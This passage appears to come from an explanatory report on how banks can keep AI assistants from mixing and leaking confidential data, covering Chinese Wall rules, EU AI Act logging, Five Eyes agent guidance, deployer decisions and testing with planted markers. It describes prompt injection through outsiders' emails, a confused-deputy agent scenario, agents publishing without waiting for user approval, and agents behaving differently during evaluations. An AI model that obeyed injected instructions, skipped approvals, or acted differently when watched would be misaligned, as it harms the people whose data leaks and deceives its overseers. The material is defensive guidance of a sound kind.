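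English courts have also applied a stricter duty than reasonable care. In *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v KPMG* (1998), KPMG held confidential information about the finances of Prince Jefri, a former client, and took on an investigation that might harm his interests. KPMG set up a barrier between the teams, but the House of Lords stopped it from continuing the work. A firm in this position has to show that there is no real risk of disclosure, and taking all reasonable steps isn't enough. The judges were sceptical of barriers that a firm improvises for one case. The decision concerned accountants who had done litigation work, and it is less clear how far it binds a bank's deal team.

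### The Chinese Wall rule

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned information barriers into a rule that software can check. All files about one company form a company dataset, and companies that compete form a conflict-of-interest class. For example, if the bank's takeover client, Alder, and its target, Birch, are competing steelmakers, they belong to the same class. Cedar, a supermarket chain that is also a client, would belong to another.

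Someone who has read nothing may open any company's files. After that, the person may open file *r* only if, for every file *c* that they have already read,

y(c) = y(r) or x(c) ≠ x(r)

- *y* is the company that a file is about.
- *x* is the conflict-of-interest class to which that company belongs.

After reading Alder's file, Dana may read more about Alder, or about Cedar, but nothing confidential about Birch. If Dana had started with Birch, the rule would have excluded Alder instead. A fixed access list can't express this rule, because what Dana may read depends on what Dana has already read. Brewer and Nash therefore have the computer keep a table of who has accessed what.

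A second rule lets a person write to a company's file only if they may open that file and can't read confidential files about any other company. Suppose a colleague named Noor advises Birch and Cedar. Without this rule, Dana could copy Alder's closing date into Cedar's file and Noor could read it there, although neither of them had opened a forbidden file.

The rules exempt sanitised information, which is disguised so that readers can't tell which company it describes. Brewer and Nash assume that the disguise works and set aside the problem of inference. That assumption is risky when an assistant can search thousands of documents and connect a disguised figure with a public one.

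### Which reader the rule should restrict

Brewer and Nash meant the rule to apply to human users. They warned against treating each combination of a user and a program as a separate reader, because a user could then open two competitors' files through two programs. An AI assistant would create the same loophole if every new chat started with no record of the files the user had already opened.

Restricting only the employee would leave a different gap if the assistant kept one running context for the whole department but replied to each person privately. Two employees could each read about one of two competitors, and the shared context would then contain information about both. The software therefore records which companies each employee and each context has read about. A memory entry counts as information about every company whose files were in the context when the assistant saved it. The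 software allows a read only if neither the employee's history nor the context's would then contain two competitors.

| Step | Request | Employee has read about | Context has read about | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana opens Alder's takeover file in the shared context | Nobody | Nobody | Allowed |
| 2 | Dana opens Cedar's accounts in the same context | Alder | Alder | Allowed, because Cedar is no competitor |
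| 3 | Dana opens Birch's file in a new context | Alder, Cedar | Nobody | Refused because of what Dana has read |
| 4 | Noor opens Birch's file in the shared context | Birch, Cedar | Alder, Cedar | Refused because of what the context has read |
| 5 | In a separate context, Noor's search finds a memory entry saved after step 2 | Birch, Cedar | Birch | Refused, because the entry counts as Alder and Cedar |

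If the bank checked only contexts, step 3 would succeed and Dana would learn both companies' plans. If it checked only employees, step 4 would put Birch's file into a context that already contained Alder's, and the next answer to either Dana or Noor could draw on both. The bank needs the check on memory for step 5, where Noor never asked for anything about Alder.

After step 2 the shared context contains information about two companies, so the writing rule forbids writing from it to either company's files. Brewer and Nash applied this rule to people. In *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, Sandhu (1992) considered that unworkable because a consultant with two clients could never record any work. He proposed different rules for people and for the programs they run. Dana's label gains each new company she reads about and never loses one. Each program gets a fixed label when Dana starts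 it, and that label may include only companies already in Dana's.

Dana could then run one context for Alder and another for Cedar, each able to read and write its own client's files. Dana could also run a context for both clients, but it could write only to files cleared for both. No context could have a label that combined Alder with Birch. This is much like having one context for each purpose, with the employee's history determining which ones the employee may open.

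Sandhu also pointed out that no computer rule can stop a consultant from leaking information to a competitor by telephone. The writing rule helps against programs that leak information without their user's knowledge, such as an AI assistant that overshares or follows instructions in a stranger's email.

Brewer and Nash's model also limits how far AI can reduce staff. They prove that a firm needs at least as many readers as the largest conflict class has companies, so a bank that advises five steelmakers needs at least five people. The bank can create any number of AI contexts, but each still needs a person who may read its output. An AI model trained on old deal files would also start every context with those companies already in its history.

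The recorded histories would be useful evidence for a regulator. The bank could check whether the history of any employee, context or memory entry includes two competing clients, without establishing what influenced any one answer. The histories would not include what Dana heard in a meeting or learned at a previous employer.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or evaluate employees. An assistant that summarises documents is probably not high-risk, but it probably would become high-risk if the bank began using it to judge analysts' performance. The bank might then have the duties of a provider as well as those of a deployer.

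The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the records must include details such as the time of each use and the input that led to a match.

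Complying with the article requires very little separation between sources, but when a context mixes them, it is hard to decide which events are relevant. In a system that judges performance, an auditor would want to know that the medical note was in the prompt. A sensible way to comply would be to record the sources in each prompt, their versions and the resulting output. The article doesn't require a record of how much each source influenced the output.

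Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise (Springlex, *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*). Deployers have a similar duty under Article 26. Providers that are financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set the following dates.

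| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and employee evaluation (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices, and their safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agent may not keep the exemption for long, since developers regularly replace the model and add tools, though not every update will count as a significant change.

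The delay doesn't affect the GDPR, which already applies to the same systems. The two laws can also conflict, because a log that helps an AI auditor may contain personal data that the bank should delete. Article 19 of the AI Act partly resolves this by letting data protection law set a different retention period for logs. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, announced in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) joint guidelines with the Commission, due in 2026, on how the two laws fit together.

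### Whether mixing sources is unlawful in itself

As worded, most of these duties don't make every mixed context unlawful, even though nothing inside the context enforces the boundaries that the law presupposes. Compliance depends on whether the bank needed the data and what else it did to protect them.

| Duty | Standard | Whether mixing alone breaches it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR security | Appropriate measures | No, if other controls suit the risk |
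| GDPR minimisation | Only necessary data | Yes, if the task didn't need one of the sources |
| HIPAA minimum necessary | Reasonable efforts | No, if the hospital made reasonable efforts to limit the data |
| US information barriers | Reasonably designed policies, which the firm enforces | No, but mixing files from both sides of a barrier is hard to justify |
| English duty of confidence to a former client | No real risk of disclosure | Possibly, if only the model's good behaviour prevents disclosure |
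| AI Act logging | Appropriate traceability | No, because the duty concerns records |

The strongest legal support for the argument is data minimisation. The GDPR counts retrieving and consulting personal data as processing, so including an unnecessary document in the prompt can be a breach even if the answer never mentions it. After the Copilot fault, Microsoft said that nobody saw anything they weren't authorised to see. That would not settle whether the processing was lawful. But if Dana asks the assistant to arrange cover for the closing, it may need both the takeover file and the HR note, and reading them together can be lawful. The bank would then have to control where the result goes.

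Lawyers and regulators differ on how well existing law suits agents. AEPD starts from the case of a human assistant doing the same job. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR*, by contrast, argues that most organisations' data protection frameworks were not designed for agents that access internal data and act with little oversight. Both can be right, because the same legal test may require new controls when software reads the data. Inside Privacy raises the more basic question of whether laws written for human decision-makers can apply coherently to such systems.

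The court decisions described here all concern people, databases and paper files, so applying them to a context window is an inference. It is fairly safe for the burden of proof, because accountability doesn't depend on the technology. It is less safe for information barriers, because the legal test is what a person knew, and an assistant can pass on a secret that nobody on the wrong side of the barrier knew beforehand.

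## What deployers must decide, document and test

However the courts come to treat mixed contexts, the bank has to run its assistant on a model with no guarantee of where the contents of the HR note will end up. The most detailed official advice for organisations in this position is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, published on 1 May 2026 with five partner agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US).

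### The Five Eyes guidance

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories.

| Category | What can go wrong | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job requires | The assistant can open payroll records when it only has to arrange cover |
| Design and configuration | Software checks a permission once and keeps relying on the result | Lee leaves the deal team, but Lee's assistant keeps its access |
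| Behaviour | The agent pursues a goal in a way nobody intended, or obeys an attacker | The assistant mentions the medical leave to make the summary complete |
| Structural | An error spreads through connected agents and tools | A sub-agent repeats the reason for the leave to a recruitment agency |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | The log lists four files but can't show which one shaped the post |

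One of their scenarios combines several of these. To avoid delays, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, because the log shows a trusted agent using access it was granted. The agencies call this a confused deputy, the same flaw Hardy described in a compiler.

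Most of the measures the agencies recommend would interrupt this attack at some point. Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and a registry should list every approved agent so that other systems can refuse the rest. A central policy service should authorise each request when the agent makes it. The agencies also recommend segmentation, which divides systems so that a break-in at one doesn't open the others, and they advise keeping high-risk agents in separate domains. Logs should record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and no agent should be able to write to them.

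A person should approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse. The agencies want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides this itself can skip the approval. Cyberhaven's agents could decide for themselves and often published before the user had replied.

A bank that did all this could still send Dana's post, unless its policy service also checked whether the post's readers were allowed to see the sources behind it.

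### Advice that still depends on the model

Some of the recommendations work only if the model behaves as intended. The agencies advise developers to structure the prompt with "a clear instruction hierarchy" and want agents to consider how far to trust each data source. This is worth doing, but the model has only a learned tendency to follow the hierarchy, and forged user requests can defeat it. Written lists of forbidden actions and filters that look for injected instructions have the same kind of weakness.

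The agencies also suggest having a second agent check the first. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10 per cent of bad posts. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 per cent of them. If they are copies of one model reading the same persuasive email, they may miss nearly the same 10 per cent, and the second check will add little. Showing the checker only the draft and the restricted records, as FLOWSEAL does, would at least keep the email away from it.

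The agencies expect individual measures to fail and recommend several overlapping ones. A bank that follows this advice should record which measures are ordinary software and which depend on a model's judgement, because an auditor can inspect the software but can only sample the model's judgements.

### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies' strictest recommendation, in the introduction, is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this rules out Dana's request, because medical leave and an unannounced takeover are both sensitive.

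The rest of the guidance is less strict. It includes controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring both human approval and agreement among several agents. An organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would rarely need these controls. The agencies also acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They probably mean the low-risk limit as a starting point, because they advise organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks and extend an agent's access in stages. Until standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

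### NIST, OWASP, Singapore and the model developers

The standards the agencies are waiting for are still some way off. NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI through overlays, which are sets of controls tailored to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, still lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. The only outline on the page covers predictive AI. ("Super intelligence" in these titles means AI. An executive order of 29 September told US agencies to use the new term.) On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to remedy those attacks, with comments due by 18 December.

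Work on agent identity is at a similar stage. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked what a demonstration project should cover. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session. The project was still only planned in November.

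In one response, the OpenID Foundation (2026) compared letting an agent sign in with an employee's credentials to giving another person your password. Its members reported seeing AI assistants at private equity firms sign in to email and SharePoint this way. The bank can already avoid this with delegated tokens.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, which the Five Eyes agencies suggest as a resource. Its entries include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and poisoned memory. The list is useful for checking whether a risk assessment has left out a type of attack, but the bank would have to add ordinary oversharing itself.

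Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, is broader. It asks organisations to limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. It's more useful for deciding who does what than how software should block a post.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* separates deterministic controls, such as a rule that blocks a network connection, from probabilistic ones, such as a classifier that estimates whether an email is hostile. The Forum accepts that detection alone isn't enough and recommends limits outside the agent's reasoning that nothing in the agent's context can override.

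For riskier uses, the Forum describes a proposal that no agent should combine private data, untrusted content and external communication, the combination Willison warned about. An email agent could, for instance, read messages only from trusted senders or write only to approved recipients. At the bank, this would deal with the stranger's email but not with Priya's case, because the channel is internal and the disclosure can happen without an attacker.

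None of these documents binds the bank. US federal agencies have to use NIST's control catalogue, but private companies can choose whether to adopt it. The agent overlays don't exist yet. A client could still write any of the documents into a contract. Where the law requires "appropriate" security, a regulator may also treat published advice as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done.

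### Seven decisions for the bank

The bank can turn the advice into a sequence of decisions, each of which leaves a record that an auditor can ask for.

1. List the sources, their owners and the combinations to forbid. Access lists settle most cases, but the bank has to write down the exceptions, such as competing clients, or a handbook rule and a rota that together reveal medical leave. It should also list the tools that could send private data out after the assistant has read a stranger's text. The record is a dated register with an owner for each source.
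2. Choose the component that will refuse a forbidden post. The document server stores who may read each file, but has no information about where the text will go. The chat server stores the channel's members, but not the origin of the text. The software that runs the agent loop can obtain both, so the check belongs there. The bank keeps each version of the policy and a log of every call that the software allowed or refused.
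3. Name who may declassify. Human resources could release a fact from the HR note, and the head of the deal team could release one from the takeover file. Dana may read both but would have to ask. Each approver needs a deputy, or staff will find a way around the rule during the first holiday. For every release, the bank records the exact text, the recipient, the approver and the time.
4. Define the permitted audience of each destination. Today's membership list isn't enough for a chat channel, because someone who joins in June may be able to scroll back to March. Guests, other software that reads the channel and outside servers that supply images also count. The bank could limit the assistant to channels with controlled membership, or repeat the check before it admits anyone new. It saves the membership list with each post.
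5. Set retention periods for the logs and for old versions of the sources. They should cover the time that people usually take to complain, within whatever limits the law sets. A person should review any request to delete records. Once a quarter, the bank can pick an old post and try to rebuild its prompt. The record is the retention schedule and the results of those attempts.
6. Test the boundaries with planted marker data, before launch and again whenever the model, a tool or a policy changes. The bank keeps the test plan, the outputs, and each failure with its repair.
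7. Record who accepts the remaining risk. The National Cyber Security Centre's David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, so some risk will be left. The signed statement should describe it concretely, for example "the assistant may include a false claim from an outside email in a channel post". It should name a senior manager and expire after a fixed period or when the assistant gains a new tool.

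The second decision is the most likely to go wrong, because deployers may naturally put the check in whichever product already has a setting for it, and that product often has only some of the information the check needs.

### Testing with planted markers

Marker data are invented facts that the bank puts in its real systems so that it can recognise them if they appear elsewhere. To test the HR boundary, the bank could create a fictional employee, Robin Vale, and file a note saying Robin will be away from 9 March for a knee operation. The note gets the same access list as a real one. A tester then asks the assistant to summarise the week for a test channel and searches the summary for Robin's name, the date and the operation. Because Robin is fictional, finding these details would show that the boundary had failed without revealing a real employee's medical history.

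The marker determines which failures the test can find. A random code such as QX-7741 is easy to search for and catches verbatim copying, but a search for it would miss a paraphrase such as "a colleague is having surgery in March". To catch paraphrases, the bank needs to plant distinctive facts and have a person or a model look for them. To test for inference, it can put half of a fact in the rota and half in the handbook, then check whether the assistant connects them.

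The tester should first request a summary that only Dana will see and check that it mentions Robin's leave, because a clean result is uninformative if the assistant never opened the note. The tester should also look for the marker in memory entries, messages to sub-agents and web search queries, since it may be there even if it stays out of the channel. After deleting the note, the tester can repeat these checks to see which copies are left.

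Where software enforces a rule, testing every route matters more than repeating the same test. If the bank has four confidential stores, six destinations and three ways for data to travel (directly, through memory or through a sub-agent), it has 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 routes to test. A test that used only the inbox would have missed the Copilot fault of January 2026.

Where the model's judgement decides, the bank also has to repeat each test many times. To be 95 per cent confident that the disclosure rate is below *p*, it needs

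n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

runs without a disclosure. At that number of runs, the chance of seeing none, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5 per cent, as in the example of rerunning an old answer. For a rate of one in 1,000, the bank needs 2,995 clean runs.

If the search for disclosures is imperfect, the bank needs more clean runs. Suppose the testers write some disclosures to check the search, and it finds only 60 per cent of them. A true rate of one in 1,000 would then appear as 0.6 in 1,000, and the bank would need about 5,000 clean runs to rule it out. Testing all 72 routes would take about 360,000 runs, which is a good reason to let software decide wherever it can.

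The markers also have to look ordinary. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. An agent might handle a note headed "Test record" about an employee called Canary more carefully than a real one.

Markers can also test integrity, as Cameron Mattis's flan recipe in effect did. The bank could plant an email asking for every summary to end with the word "marzipan". If the word appears, the assistant has followed an outsider's instruction, but its absence shows only that this wording failed.

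### Who is responsible for which part

The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a responsibility shared by developers, deployers, tool providers, outside services and users. Developers work on resistance to prompt injection and memory poisoning. Deployers can isolate the agent, limit its access, monitor it and keep audit logs. This division suits a company that builds its own agent on another company's model. A bank that buys a finished assistant usually can't change how the vendor isolates the assistant or add a field to its log, so much of the deployer's responsibility falls to the vendor.

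| Party | What it controls | What the bank should have on file |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, the instruction hierarchy, model versions | Injection test results for the exact model in use, and notice before it changes |
| Application vendor | The agent loop, retrieval, checks on tool calls, the contents of the log | A description of each check, full access to the logs, and prompt notice of faults |
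| The bank | Access lists, audiences, approvals, which tools to connect | Its own register, policies and test results |

The contract must require the vendor to notify the deployer of faults. Without such notice, a bank that relied on Copilot's audit log while the log was omitting files could have unknowingly given its regulator incomplete records.

Clients and regulators are likely to turn to the bank first, whoever caused the fault. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio argues that deploying an agent doesn't transfer accountability, so "the vendor is never the answer". Vendors can have legal duties of their own, so this overstates the law, but it's a sensible assumption for planning.

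Inside the organisation, Nandakumara would make the business leader who approved the use responsible for the outcome, and the chief information security officer responsible for what the agent can reach and how quickly someone can stop it. The advantage is that the person who benefits from wider use of the agent also has to answer for it. Security teams often become responsible only because nobody else has been named.

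The parties also need to agree on what counts as an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary advice, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's limits. Actions that an attacker directed don't qualify, so the definition would exclude EchoLeak. A bank that adopted this definition would need to cover prompt injection separately, and should state whether an accidental disclosure to a colleague counts.

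### What organisations report doing

Surveys suggest that few organisations have got this far. Illumio, which sells software for dividing networks into isolated zones, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 49 per cent said they could fully see and audit every action an agent takes. But Zorz, who covered the same survey in October, reports that 84 per cent claimed visibility into how AI systems access data.

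The more specific question produced the lower figure, 49 per cent, and even that is probably too high, because respondents may not know about gaps like the one in Copilot's log.

The survey also found that 69 per cent of respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only 25 per cent named an explicit list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. About a quarter said AI had accessed data it shouldn't have.

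Confidence also exceeded enforcement in a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94 per cent were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, while 33 per cent had enforced this. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a survey of 1,253 cybersecurity professionals for Netskope, 73 per cent of organisations had AI tools and 7 per cent enforced their policies in real time. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) found that 21 per cent used shared credentials or broad service accounts to govern agents' access.

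The exact percentages deserve little weight. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* describes a survey by the data-protection company Rubrik, in which 23 per cent of more than 1,600 leaders reported full visibility of their agents. With random samples of this size, each figure would vary by chance by only about three percentage points, so most of the difference from Illumio's 49 or 84 per cent must come from who answered and how they understood the question.

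All these sponsors sell products for the problem they measured, and respondents reported on their own organisations. A more convincing study would pick an agent's action at random and ask the organisation to reconstruct it. Still, companies have little reason to exaggerate their own weaknesses, so the finding that many can't audit their agents is easier to believe than the finding that half can.

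### How widely to use agents

Restraint has drawbacks, and many companies have already decided against it. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) shows that agents are now ordinary office software, though it doesn't measure how sensitive their work is. An Economist Enterprise survey, supported by Rubrik and carried by the news agency AAP, covered more than 800 business decision-makers whose organisations run agents. Ninety per cent said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them.

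If the bank bans the assistant, Dana may paste the takeover file into a personal chatbot, where the bank has neither an access check nor a log. An approved assistant with modest controls would be safer. Labelling a whole task "sensitive" is also crude, because the risk depends partly on who receives the output. Summarising the HR note for Dana alone is much less risky than summarising it for a channel, even though the assistant reads the same text in both cases.

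The main reason to limit the agent's access is that the bank can't undo a disclosure. It can reverse many payments and restore a deleted file, but it can't make Priya forget that the analyst is on medical leave. Permissions are also easier to extend than to withdraw. Nandakumara told Zorz that organisations put off strict limits until they understand an agent better, "but that day rarely comes", because nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful.

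The argument for starting narrowly is stronger for confidential data, though the Five Eyes limit restricts more than it needs to. The bank could let the assistant read sensitive files when the answer goes only to Dana, provided that the context contains no text from outsiders and the answer can't load anything from an outside server. Posts to other people would come from a separate context containing only what they may all read. A person would still handle any publishing outside the bank. This allows more than the agencies recommend, so the manager who accepts the remaining risk should also record why the bank departed from their advice.
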